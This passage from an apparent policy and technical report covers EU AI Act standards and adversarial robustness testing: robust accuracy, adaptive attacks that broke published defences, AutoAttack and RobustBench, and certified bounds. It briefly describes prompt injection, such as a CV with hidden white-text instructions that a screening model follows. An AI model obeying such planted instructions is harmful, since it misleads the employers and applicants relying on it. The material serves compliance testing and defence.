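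EN 18286 was the first of these standards to reach the Official Journal. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a standard for any sector, with requirements for setting up and maintaining a quality management system. BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) explains that it supports Article 17. It therefore gives no presumption of conformity with Article 15. A company could meet every requirement of the standard and keep thorough records of its attack tests even if its system failed all of them.

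BSI, the British standards body, announced the publication of EN 18286 on 24 July. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, the standard became applicable almost twelve weeks later, on 14 October, when the Commission's decision giving it legal effect appeared in the Official Journal.

The other standards were still in development in October. The cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, has been a public draft since May 2026 ("pr" marks a provisional text). The robustness standard is further behind. DIN, the German standards body, lists it as a separate project in its *AI trustworthiness framework*, with the planned number EN 18229-5 and a starting date of 4 August 2026. That left just under sixteen months until the rules for Annex III systems apply, and the experts have to write the text, consult on it and approve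 it before the Commission begins its review.

If the standards are late again, providers will still have to comply and explain in their technical documentation how their own solutions meet the law, without a presumption of conformity. The Commission could adopt common specifications instead. The European Union has also told the Commission to request standards that combine the AI Act with product laws such as those on medical devices. These combined standards will take even longer, because they are meant to build on AI Act standards that the Commission has already cited.

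### Two other routes for cybersecurity

A provider can also gain a presumption that its system meets the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 of the AI Act by having it certified under a voluntary scheme for digital products created under the EU's Cybersecurity Act. Under Article 42(2), the presumption applies only if the Official Journal contains a reference to the scheme, and only as far as the certificate covers those requirements. A statement of conformity, which the manufacturer issues itself, counts in the same way but is allowed only at the lowest level of assurance.

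The EU's first certification scheme, adopted in 2024, evaluates a product against a document that lists the relevant threats and security functions. If the document for a tumour detector lists only the login, encryption and update mechanism, the certificate supports a presumption of compliance for those, but not for the detector's handling of scans that an attacker has altered to hide a tumour.

Manufacturers can also show compliance through the Cyber Resilience Act. Under a new paragraph in Article 42 of the AI Act, a system that meets the conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act "shall be deemed to comply" with Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. One condition is that the manufacturer's declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 requires, so "deemed" is less final than it sounds. Under Recital 77, the manufacturer's risk assessment should also consider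 data poisoning and adversarial attacks. Securing passwords and updates is therefore not enough to meet the condition.

Many high-risk systems cannot use this route. The Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices, including the tumour detector. It would cover a CV screener that employers install on their computers, but generally not one offered only through a website, because it applies to cloud services only where they support a product's functions. As adopted, its main obligations begin on 11 December 2027, nine days after the AI Act's rules for Annex III systems.

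The supporting standards are at an early stage here too. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* reports that the first appeared on 18 November 2026 and that more than 30 are in preparation. The first sets general principles for managing security from design to the end of support, so a provider looking for a test of adversarial examples will find little help in it. Later standards will cover particular products, such as routers, browsers and password managers.

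### The draft cybersecurity standard

The document most relevant to deliberate attacks is prEN 18282, published as CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) and prepared by a working group on AI cybersecurity. Only a sample is public. It contains the introduction, the scope and many of the definitions, but only the titles of clauses 5 to 12, which contain the requirements. The text may change after consultation.

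The clause titles show the order of work. The provider determines the relevant circumstances (clause 6), identifies vulnerabilities specific to AI (clause 7) and threats (clause 8), decides which risks are relevant (clause 9), and selects measures against them (clause 10). For a CV screener, a relevant circumstance is that anyone can submit a document. The vulnerability might be that the model follows instructions in a CV, and the threat is an applicant who adds one in white text. The risk depends on how often applicants would try this and how much harm it would do. One measure would be to strip hidden text from each file. The results feed into the risk management that Article 9 already requires, since the draft does not create a separate system.

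CEN-CENELEC's definition of cybersecurity risk could cause trouble. It covers potential loss or disruption from an incident, and a note refers to harm "to an organization", whereas the Act is concerned with harm to people. An attack on a CV screener may not harm the employer, who still hires someone competent, but an honest applicant loses the job. The draft also includes the Act's broader definition of risk, and its introduction mentions harm to health, safety and fundamental rights. A provider would be wise to use the broader definition when deciding which attacks matter.

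Clause 10 applies the Act's five verbs to each of its five groups of attack, giving 25 subclauses with titles such as "Prevent" and "Detect". For data poisoning, prevention could mean restricting who may add training records, and detection could mean looking for records that do not fit the rest. The provider might respond by halting the next training round and resolve the problem by removing the bad records and retraining. CEN-CENELEC defines a control as a measure to limit or contain the consequences over time, so having a recruiter review every rejection would probably count as one.

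A sixth group covers generative AI, including large language models, but its title has no such subdivision and the clause takes up about a page at most. This seems thin for technology now used to read CVs and draft decisions. The definitions cover it more fully, including both indirect prompt injection, in which the instructions arrive through a document or web page, and direct prompt injection, in which the attacker types them. Many jailbreaks are of the direct kind, so the drafters appear to treat a user who types a jailbreak as a possible attacker under Article 15(5), although they cannot settle what "unauthorised third party" means in the Act.

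Other definitions affect what a provider would test. An adversarial example must contain a "small perturbation", which fits a scan with slightly altered pixels better than a CV that an applicant has completely rewritten. The definition of model evasion has no such limit, so it probably covers the rewritten CV. The definition of data poisoning includes tampering with information that a finished system retrieves while in use, such as a bank's internal handbook, whereas the Act refers only to manipulating the training data set.

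Clause 11 covers testing. Its titles include poisoning resistance, adversarial testing, assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, and red-team testing, in which a team acts as the attacker. Another title, "Life cycle triggers", suggests that certain events will require new tests. No title mentions mathematical proof or statistical confidence, so attack tests seem likely to be the main kind of evidence, though the clauses themselves may allow others.

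The subclause on acceptance criteria would set how good a test result has to be. According to the contents list, it shares a single page with parts of several other subclauses. That leaves little room for thresholds for each attack and use, so it more likely covers how providers should set their own. The scope includes "objective criteria" for judging whether a measure achieves its goal. Criteria can be objective without specifying numbers, for instance if they require the provider to fix its threshold before testing.

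The introduction to CEN-CENELEC's standard states that AI-specific cybersecurity risks "cannot be fully eliminated" and that the document "does not provide guarantees against all possible attacks". This is consistent with the Act, which accepts some residual risk. But once the Commission cites the standard, a provider who follows it will be presumed to comply even if a known type of attack still sometimes works.

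Another principle allows a provider to use alternative measures where a technique is "not reasonably attainable", if it justifies them in its technical documentation. Some flexibility is unavoidable, because a defence designed for images may have no equivalent for text. But when a provider assesses its own system, nobody else has to read the justification before the system goes on sale.

The draft covers only weaknesses specific to AI and leaves conventional security, such as protecting servers and passwords, to other standards. A provider who followed it fully would therefore have a presumption of conformity with only part of Article 15(5). An annex lists which of the Act's requirements the standard is meant to cover, and providers should read it before they rely on the rest of the standard.

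### Standards that give no presumption

ISO/IEC 24029, an international series of standards on the robustness of neural networks, already offers practical help. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) reports that Part 1 surveys three kinds of method. Statistical methods measure how far performance falls when the data change, formal methods prove properties mathematically under restrictive assumptions, and empirical methods rely on experiment, observation and expert judgement. Part 2 covers formal methods, and a planned Part 3 is expected to cover attacks and shifts in data.

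European standards bodies have adopted Part 1 as a technical report. Tamponi and colleagues call it a harmonised standard, but the Commission has not cited it for the AI Act, so it creates no presumption of conformity. It also applies only to neural networks, so a lender that scores applicants with decision trees could not use it.

ETSI, Europe's standards organisation for telecommunications, has published EN 304 223 on AI security. Digital Watch's *New ETSI standard defines cybersecurity rules for AI systems* describes thirteen principles covering a system's life from design to retirement. They address data poisoning and indirect prompt injection, and apply to suppliers and operators of neural networks, including generative AI. Although EN 304 223 is a full European Standard, following it gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act either. The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC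 for the AI Act standards, and it has not cited ETSI's.

A provider can still apply either standard and list it in its technical documentation. An assessor might accept it as evidence of good practice, but the provider would have to show that following it was enough to meet Article 15.

### Should a standard set the threshold?

Tamponi and colleagues argue that general standards without clear tests, metrics and thresholds leave too much to the provider's interpretation and could lead to superficial compliance. For example, one company might decide that its CV screener may fail on at most 2 per cent of manipulated CVs, while a competitor allows 30 per cent. Both justify their limits, run the tests and meet the limits they set. If the standard governs only the procedure, both products receive the same presumption of conformity, and an employer sees the same CE mark on each.

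The paper's main argument is that "robust" has no practical meaning until somebody specifies what must remain stable and against which changes. It compares two studies of neural networks that read medical images. One tested a network that detects kidney cancer in tissue slides against six attacks, each at three strengths. The other trained a network to detect signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen, then tested it on American X-rays. Both measured how much worse the network became at telling positive from negative cases, so a standard that required only "a robustness test" would accept either, even though the tuberculosis study involved no attacks.

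Tamponi and colleagues use the comparison to show that different settings call for different tests. They are right, but the Act gives providers less freedom than the example suggests. Article 15(5) applies to every high-risk system, so the maker of the tuberculosis system would also have to consider attacks. A provider could not address population shift alone on the grounds that it was easier to measure.

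They propose layered standards. General standards would set the vocabulary and principles, and standards for each field would identify the changes that matter there and guide the choice of tests. The standards organisations would also maintain a repository of methods and benchmarks, to which providers could contribute their experience. The repository would be easier to update than a standard, but providers' contributions would be for information only and so would not create a presumption of conformity.

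Defenders of general standards can reply that no single threshold suits every use, because the same attack success rate does more harm in a tumour detector than in a CV screener. The rate also depends on the testers' effort. The same model might fail on 4 per cent of inputs when testers make 100 attempts at each and on 60 per cent when they make 10,000. A threshold set in 2027 could be meaningless by 2029 if someone finds a stronger attack, and Tamponi and colleagues acknowledge that benchmarks can become obsolete within months. Companies also have an incentive to train their models only to pass the test if it is fixed and public.

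These objections are strong against a single number for all high-risk AI, but much weaker against numbers for particular uses or rules on how hard a provider must try to break its own system. The Commission's request to the standards organisations allows for both. As Tamponi and colleagues describe it, the request calls for verifiable specifications, permits rules for particular sectors and uses, and requires at least a range of technical options where a standard cannot cover every purpose. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, prefers a few general requirements, with sector-specific ones only where strictly necessary. It also wants the general requirements to be "sufficiently prescriptive and clear", but Tamponi and colleagues doubt that a general standard can be.

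A general standard could do more than *Lost in Vagueness* allows. It could require adaptive attacks, a minimum number of attempts and a published threshold, without setting that threshold. The screener with the 30 per cent limit might still pass, but its provider would have to disclose the figure to buyers. Standards for individual fields could then add limits where experts agree on them. That order also seems more realistic, because the standards organisations are more than a year late with the general texts and would need many more experts to write one for each use. The titles in prEN 18282, which appeared about six months after the paper, suggest that its drafters have addressed attacker knowledge and test design, but not thresholds.

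### Who decides what goes into a standard

Whether a standard contains thresholds, and which techniques count as reasonably attainable, depends on the experts in JTC 21, the joint committee of CEN and CENELEC that drafts the AI standards. The public cannot see the committee's agendas, minutes or membership. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the work, but outsiders cannot check this without the membership list. The group had asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations, and officials replied in August 2025 that they held no documents containing them.

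The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry in September 2025. The European Commission replied that standardisation is a private activity based on consensus, and that it may check whether a text follows the law but may not rewrite the technical content. Seven of its officials attend as observers and advisers. The Commission reviews each finished standard before citing it, and the European Parliament or a member state can object afterwards. These safeguards should catch a standard that omits data poisoning. They are less likely to catch one that mentions every attack but requires very little testing, because how much testing to require is a technical choice.

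In April 2026 the European Ombudsman, Anjinho, asked for a meeting to discuss what legal means the Commission had to require more openness. In her letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she points out that harmonised standards are part of EU law. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that the public interest requires access to finished harmonised standards, but it did not decide whether the same applies to minutes and lists of participants.

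On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to make the development of the AI standards more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). She cannot force the Commission to act. By then the cybersecurity draft was six months old, but the robustness project was less than four months old, so openness could still affect most of the work on it.

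## Testing a model against manipulated inputs

To set a threshold for evasion attacks, a provider first needs a metric. Researchers mostly use robust accuracy, which is a model's accuracy under the worst permitted changes to its inputs. Nearly all the evidence about robust accuracy comes from image classifiers, and in much of it researchers found that earlier measurements were too optimistic.

### Defining robust accuracy

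For a model $f$ and $n$ test inputs $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$, robust accuracy at size $\varepsilon$ is

$$\text{RA}(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\ \text{ for every }\delta\text{ with }\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon\big].$$

The bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. "Every change" includes no change, so robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, which is the accuracy on unaltered inputs.

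The double bars stand for a norm, a rule for measuring the size of a change. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single value in the image. The $\ell_2$ norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, or the straight-line distance. Most published results use an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, such as cats and ships, with 10,000 test images. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so an attacker may raise or lower each of the 3,072 values in an image by up to 8, about 3 per cent of the range.

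Another common test limits the $\ell_2$ norm to 0.5, with values scaled to run from 0 to 1. Shifting every value by 8/255 gives an $\ell_2$ norm of about 1.74, more than three times that limit. But under the $\ell_2$ limit an attacker can move a single value by half the range, about sixteen times as far as the $\ell_\infty$ limit allows. A robust accuracy of 70 per cent is therefore hard to interpret without the norm and the value of $\varepsilon$.

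### Why a test gives only an upper bound

With 17 possible settings for each of 3,072 values, an attacker can make up to $17^{3072}$ versions of one small photograph, a number with nearly 3,800 digits. Nobody can try them all, so testers search for one that the model misclassifies. The usual method, projected gradient descent, uses the model's gradient, which describes how its error responds to a tiny change in each pixel. It changes the image in small steps towards greater error and brings it back whenever it leaves the perturbation set. Finding a misclassified version proves that the image isn't robust, but a failed search doesn't prove that it is, because the search may have missed one.

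Suppose a model classifies 9,300 of 10,000 unaltered images correctly. It still classifies 7,000 correctly under a weak attack, but only 5,200 under a stronger set of attacks. The model's robust accuracy on these images is then at most 52 per cent. A provider who stopped after the weak attack would have reported 70 per cent, at least 18 points too high. The true figure could be 50 per cent or 5 per cent, and only a mathematical proof can establish a lower bound.

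An image counts as robust only if every attack in the set fails on it, so adding an attack can lower the percentage of robust images but never raise it. As an estimate for new images of the same kind, that percentage also has a sampling error of about one point either way.

A report should also state the denominator of an attack success rate, because the same test can give different figures. In this example, the attacks turned 4,100 correct answers into wrong ones, which is 44 per cent of the 9,300 images the model originally got right. All the wrong answers under attack, including the 700 that were wrong from the start, make up 48 per cent of the full set.

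### Adversarial training

The most successful defence for image classifiers is to train them on attacked images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, expressed this as a problem with two parts:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $L$ for its loss, a measure of how wrong it is. In the inner part, the attacker finds the permitted change that makes the loss as large as possible. In the outer part, the trainer chooses parameters that keep this worst-case loss small on average. In practice, the computer attacks a batch of training images, adjusts the model to classify the attacked versions correctly, and then repeats the process on the next batch with the adjusted model.

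If the computer could solve the inner problem exactly and the worst-case loss were tiny for every input, no permitted change could fool the model. But the computer only searches for the maximum and may miss it, so adversarial training has the same weakness as testing. Mądry and colleagues tested how serious this was by starting the search from 100,000 random points around each of a few images. The searches ended at very similar losses, which suggested that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better. The researchers acknowledged that isolated changes with a much larger loss might still exist.

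"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" (2017) presented a CIFAR-10 model that kept 46 per cent accuracy under the strongest attacks tried in the paper. Later testers with better attacks have reduced that only to 44 per cent. Few other defences from that period have held up as well.

### Defences that looked robust

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted that year by ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were supposed to withstand white-box attackers, though none came with a proof. Seven worked mainly by disrupting the gradient. Some put the image through a cleaning step that has no usable gradient, others added randomness so that the gradient differed each time, and others repeated a computation so often that the gradient became vanishingly small or enormous. Images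 that could fool these models still existed, but the standard search could no longer find them.

Athalye and colleagues adapted their attacks to each design and defeated six of the seven completely and one partly. On their own, four of the defences had zero accuracy under attack, and the other three had 5, 9 and 55 per cent. The two defences that didn't depend on spoiled gradients were both forms of adversarial training. One of them, Mądry and colleagues' method, kept 47 per cent accuracy.

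Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs of a spoiled gradient. One is that a black-box attack beats a white-box one. Another is that attacks sometimes fail even with no limit on the change, when they should always succeed because the attacker could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog. Other researchers began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warned that the list does not cover every case and so cannot prove a defence sound. Athalye and colleagues had already said that it might be incomplete.

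By 2020 nearly everyone who proposed a defence also tested it with adaptive attacks. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-examined thirteen such defences from leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of all of them. One of these, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the largest values in each layer of the network, which makes the output jump when the input changes slightly. Its inventors reported 50 per cent robust accuracy when they combined it with adversarial training. When Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps in their search for manipulated inputs, accuracy fell to 0.16 per cent, far below what adversarial training alone would have achieved.

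Another of the thirteen tried to detect adversarial examples by checking whether random noise changed the model's scores unusually. It appeared to catch 71 per cent of attacks in the original tests, but it caught none when the attack was designed to evade it.

A third defence used so much randomness that it misclassified unaltered images 5 to 10 per cent of the time when Tramèr and colleagues submitted them repeatedly. An attacker could therefore send the same image until the model made a mistake. At a 5 per cent error rate, fourteen attempts give a better than even chance of at least one mistake, since $1-0.95^{14}\approx0.51$. Robust accuracy measured with one attempt per image would not account for this.

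Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so the fact that they broke all of them is not an estimate of how often published defences fail. But all the inventors who replied accepted the results. Writing "we used adaptive attacks" in the technical documentation proves little, because many of the thirteen teams could have written the same, often after reusing an attack adapted to a different defence. An assessor needs to see how the testers changed their attack to suit this particular model, and what they tried that did not work.

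### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. At about the same time, Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tried to automate as much of the testing as possible, because they had noticed that researchers often tested their own defences with badly chosen settings. For example, a search for adversarial inputs can fail because a model's scores are on a very large scale. The model's confidence in each answer is then close to 100%, and the computer rounds the gradient to zero. Dividing all the scores by a constant makes the weakness visible again without changing any of the model's decisions.

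Croce and Hein's AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings. Two are improved versions of projected gradient descent, one looks for the smallest change to an image that makes the model misclassify it, and one is a black-box attack with 5,000 queries per image. They ran it on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, and in all but two cases found a lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported. For 13 models, it was more than 10 percentage points lower. They offered AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and did not consider it the strongest possible attack.

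RobustBench, a public leaderboard that grew out of this work, tests every model with AutoAttack. Its organisers argue that testers can usually estimate robustness accurately without adaptive attacks if the leaderboard restricts which models it accepts. RobustBench therefore excludes models that use randomness or run an optimisation loop for each input, because these features often make gradient-based attacks harder without adding much real robustness. The organisers also welcome adaptive attacks from outsiders and rank models by "best known" robust accuracy, the lowest anyone has found.

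In April 2026 the top CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench was a model that Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained for *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. The table compares it with an ordinary model, the 2017 model, k-winners-take-all, MeanSparse and a 2021 defence. MeanSparse adds an operation to Bartoldson and colleagues' network. The 2021 defence uses a neural ODE, which treats part of the network as a continuous process. All figures are percentages, for an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255 or very slightly less.

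| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) | Best known robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14 | 44.04 | 44.04 |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68 | 73.71 | 73.71 |
| MeanSparse | 93.60 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| Neural ODE defence | 93.73 | 71.28 | 64.20 |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.28 | 18.50 | 7.40 |

For standard networks with adversarial training, other attacks have rarely lowered the robust accuracy measured with AutoAttack by more than a few hundredths of a point. The larger drops in the table, of 2 to 11 points, were in models with unusual components. These results suggest that AutoAttack works well on the kind of model it was built for, but that a provider whose model has an extra defensive component still needs people to attack that component specifically.

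RobustBench also lists a small network with a robust accuracy of 32.64 per cent in testing and a proof that it is at least 32.24 per cent, so the true value must lie between the two. Its accuracy on unmanipulated inputs is only 44.73 per cent.

### Problems with the benchmark

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes AutoAttack as widely considered the most reliable benchmark. But recent work has found problems with how people run such tests and compare the results.

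Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, cite the AI Act as a reason to check the attacks themselves. They tested 102 attacks on nine networks, gave each attack the same computing budget, and scored it by how close it came to the best result that any of them achieved. One of the attacks in AutoAttack scored 90.9 per cent in one software library's version and 26 per cent in the version from another library, ART. The two versions differed in details such as the number of restarts. A provider could therefore use a well-known attack from a well-known library, document it honestly and still greatly overstate its model's robustness. The test report should name the library and version, and testers should first confirm that their software reproduces a published result.

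The leaderboard is also a poor guide to which training method is best. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) points out that the leaderboard's entries differ in network design, training budget and use of artificial images, and cites evidence that training on huge artificial data sets can inflate robustness estimates. The top entry used 300 million artificial images. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) repeats an older criticism that AutoAttack changes images enough for a detector to spot them easily, and that its results depend on image resolution. An easily detected attack is still useful for finding the worst case, but it may exaggerate the danger to a system that screens its inputs.

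Finally, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) notes that the leaderboard's newest model dates from 2024 and that its image collections have not changed for years. Researchers may have made progress since then without submitting their models, so a provider should not treat the top score as the state of the art.

### The cost in accuracy

Adversarial training usually makes a model less accurate on unaltered inputs. Bunzel measured this loss of accuracy by comparing 186 robust models from RobustBench with ordinary ones. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, robust models were on average 8.5 points less accurate than ordinary models of the same design. On CIFAR-10, the average gap was 7.6 points under the $\ell_\infty$ limit and 3.5 points under the weaker $\ell_2$ limit. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the average gap was 14 points for the ten models with an exact match.

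These figures are rough. About half of Bunzel's comparisons use an ordinary model of a related design because nobody had published the accuracy of one with the same design, although all the ImageNet comparisons are direct matches. Bunzel also compares robust models with the best ordinary models of any design, which more than doubles the ImageNet gap to 17.9 points. This larger gap partly reflects the advantages of newer and bigger networks, so it overstates the accuracy lost to adversarial training, but it is still relevant to a buyer who could choose one of those networks instead.

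Ilyas and colleagues' experiments with non-robust features suggest why making a model robust can reduce its accuracy. If faint patterns that an attacker can easily reverse help to predict the label, a model that learns to ignore them gives up useful information. Other researchers think this loss of accuracy is avoidable, and Nolte and colleagues describe the debate as still open. The case that it is avoidable begins with the distance between classes. If any two images from different classes are always more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, then in principle a classifier that gave each input the label of the nearest of all possible real images would be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust at size $\varepsilon$. But training has to find such a classifier from a limited number of examples, which is difficult.

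Some results on RobustBench also suggest that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness may not be inevitable. One entry combines an ordinary network with a robust one and reaches 68.06 per cent robust accuracy and 95.23 per cent clean accuracy, slightly above the 94.78 per cent of the leaderboard's own ordinary model. But it uses two large networks and 50 million artificial images, and the best ordinary model in Bunzel's comparison reaches 99.5 per cent. Providers should still expect some loss of accuracy with current methods and measure it on their own data.

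### How much scale can help

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen from 46 per cent in 2017 to 74 per cent, largely because researchers used bigger networks and more training data. Wang (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, describes similar gains from larger models on ImageNet, but notes that scaling up takes a lot of computation because the images are attacked throughout training. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, a training step with the usual ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

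Bartoldson and colleagues estimated how far this progress could continue. They trained networks of eight sizes on different amounts of artificial data and fitted a formula which, for data of perfect quality, becomes

$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E.$$

$N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the data set grow, but $E$ stays the same. Converted into accuracy, the formula predicts a ceiling of about 90 per cent. Getting close to it would take roughly $10^{30}$ computing operations, a hundred thousand times the threshold at which the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. This is a very long extrapolation, since the paper's best model took a little over $10^{21}$ operations. It also assumes that training methods stay as they are.

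The predicted ceiling led the team to examine the attacked images. Three team members and the language model GPT-4 tried to classify the 2,629 images their best model had got wrong. They judged 727 of these invalid, meaning that the attack had changed the picture so much that its original label no longer fitted. Some showed nothing recognisable, while others clearly looked like a different animal. Without the invalid images, the model's score rises from 73.7 to 79.5 per cent. Assuming people would correctly classify every image the model did, their average score on the full set would be 90.5 per cent, close to the predicted ceiling.

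Three judges from the same team are too few to establish an exact figure. The finding still matters for anyone setting a threshold, because a model can lose points for failing to recognise a horse that no longer looks like one. If an attack on a tumour detector completely erases the tumour from the scan, a radiologist could not find it in the altered scan either. Checking that the scan came from the scanner would help in that case, but a better model would not.

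### What a provider should declare

A provider that applies adversarial training must declare the accuracy of the model it sells in the instructions for use. Combining the clean accuracy of an ordinary version with the robust accuracy of a defended one would be misleading, since no customer could buy a model with both. The provider should report both figures for the model it sells, along with the norm, $\varepsilon$ and the attacks used. It should also state that robust accuracy is "at most" the measured figure, because the test result is an upper bound.

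Whether the defence is worth its cost depends on how often attacks occur. If attackers manipulate a share $q$ of the inputs, overall accuracy is

$$(1-q)\times\text{clean accuracy}+q\times\text{robust accuracy}.$$

The ordinary model on the RobustBench leaderboard fails on every attacked image. The leaderboard's top model is more accurate overall when attackers manipulate more than 1.5 per cent of the images. If the ordinary model instead had 99.5 per cent clean accuracy and still failed under every attack, that threshold would be 7.3 per cent. This almost fivefold difference is a good reason for providers to report how accurate their model would have been without the defence.

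The calculation treats all errors as equally harmful and assumes attackers strong enough to find the worst case. A provider of a tumour detector would have to give missed tumours more weight than false alarms. Nolte and colleagues also note that Annex IV requires accuracy for the specific groups of people the system is meant to be used on, as well as overall. An average loss of two points could hide a loss of ten for patients with an uncommon body type, so the provider should repeat the comparison for each group.

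Benchmark scores cannot replace these measurements. According to RobustBench, the best robust accuracy at the same $\ell_\infty$ limit falls from 73.7 per cent on CIFAR-10 to 42.7 per cent on CIFAR-100. If going from ten classes to a hundred makes that much difference, a score on photographs of cats and ships is very weak evidence of robustness on X-rays.

### Changes outside the perturbation set

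Robust accuracy measured at 8/255 doesn't show how a model handles changes of 9/255, and an attacker has no reason to stay within the limit. Testers can reduce this problem by plotting robust accuracy against $\varepsilon$, as Cinà and colleagues do, which shows whether accuracy falls gradually or collapses just beyond the value the model was trained for. Athalye and colleagues also note that training only against $\ell_\infty$ changes gives limited protection under other norms. *Auto-ART* (2026) cites a benchmark of 16 models, nine types of attack and 20 strengths, in which the worst-case results were worse than random guessing.

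Physical attacks fit the usual limits badly. A sticker on a road sign alters a small part of the picture, but it changes the pixels there by far more than 3 per cent, so the benchmark excludes it. The benchmark also includes many changes that someone with a sticker could not make, because the camera's angle and the light alter the image again, so they cannot control each pixel. Testers can simulate many angles and lighting conditions, but the provider of a face-recognition system should also put printed patterns in front of a real camera.

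Credit files resemble the benchmark even less. An applicant cannot alter their age or their repayment history at the bank, but can state a different purpose for the loan, ask for a longer term or borrow money from a relative to raise their account balance for a day. None of these changes has to be small. A 3 per cent limit on changes to each field would include tiny changes to the applicant's age, which are impossible, and exclude doubling the bank balance, which is easy. The limit has no meaning for a field such as the purpose of the loan.

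A more useful perturbation set lists the fields an applicant can manipulate and the values each could take. If there are few such fields, a computer may be able to test every combination. With 8 loan purposes, 5 terms and 100 levels of bank balance, there are only 4,000 combinations for each applicant. Testing them all would give the provider the exact robust accuracy for that set instead of an upper bound. If the applicant could also change ten more fields with ten values each, there would be 40 trillion combinations, too many to test, and the provider would have to go back to searching for ones that cause errors.

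The provider must also decide which changes ought to affect the score. An applicant who pays off a debt becomes a better credit risk, so the score should improve, but it should not improve for someone who borrows money for a day to look richer. A test that counted every changed decision as a successful attack would treat the model's correct response to the repaid debt as a failure.

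## Proving that small input changes cannot alter the output

Robustness certificates give a lower bound on robust accuracy, which attack tests cannot do. This bound, called certified accuracy, is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly and for which there is a proof that small changes cannot alter the output.

Formal verification, the subject of Part 2 of ISO/IEC 24029, finds these proofs by working through the model's arithmetic for every permitted input at once. Randomised smoothing runs the model on many noisy copies of the input and takes a vote over the outputs, without using the model's inner workings.

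### Bounding a network layer by layer

Consider a toy tumour detector with two inputs, the brightness of two pixels, and two neurons:

$$h_1=\max(0,\,x_1+x_2),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\,x_1-x_2),\qquad s=h_1-h_2-0.5.$$

The function $\max(0,z)$, known as a ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The detector reports a tumour when the score $s$ is positive. If $x_1=0.6$ and $x_2=0.4$, the neurons output 1 and 0.2, so the score is 0.3 and the detector reports a tumour.

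Suppose an attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.05. Then $x_1$ lies between 0.55 and 0.65, and $x_2$ between 0.35 and 0.45, so $h_1$ lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and $h_2$ between 0.1 and 0.3. The score is $h_1 - h_2 - 0.5$, so it cannot be lower than $0.9 - 0.3 - 0.5 = 0.1$. That is positive, so none of the infinitely many permitted changes can hide the tumour. In a larger network, the computer uses the bounds on each layer to work out the bounds on the next.

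With a limit of 0.12, the same calculation gives a lowest score of $-0.18$, so it cannot rule out an attack, even though none exists at that size. The calculation combined the smallest $h_1$, which requires $x_1=0.48$, with the largest $h_2$, which requires $x_1=0.72$, and one pixel cannot have both values. A failed proof is therefore not evidence that an attack exists.

Splitting the problem into cases removes the error. Where $x_1$ is at least as large as $x_2$, the score simplifies to $2x_2-0.5$, which cannot fall below 0.06. Where $x_1$ is smaller, $h_2$ is zero and the score is $x_1+x_2-0.5$, which cannot fall below 0.26. Both minimums are positive, so the detector is robust. An attacker needs changes of 0.15 to remove the tumour report, but simple intervals can no longer prove robustness at 0.075.

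Carrying formulas through the network instead of numbers improves the bound with less computation and no splitting. On the permitted inputs, $h_2$ never exceeds the line $\tfrac{11}{12}(x_1-x_2+0.04)$. Substituting this line for $h_2$ in the score accounts for both neurons depending on the same $x_1$ and gives a lower bound of 0.04. This is slightly below the true minimum but enough for a proof.

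### Why exact verification is hard

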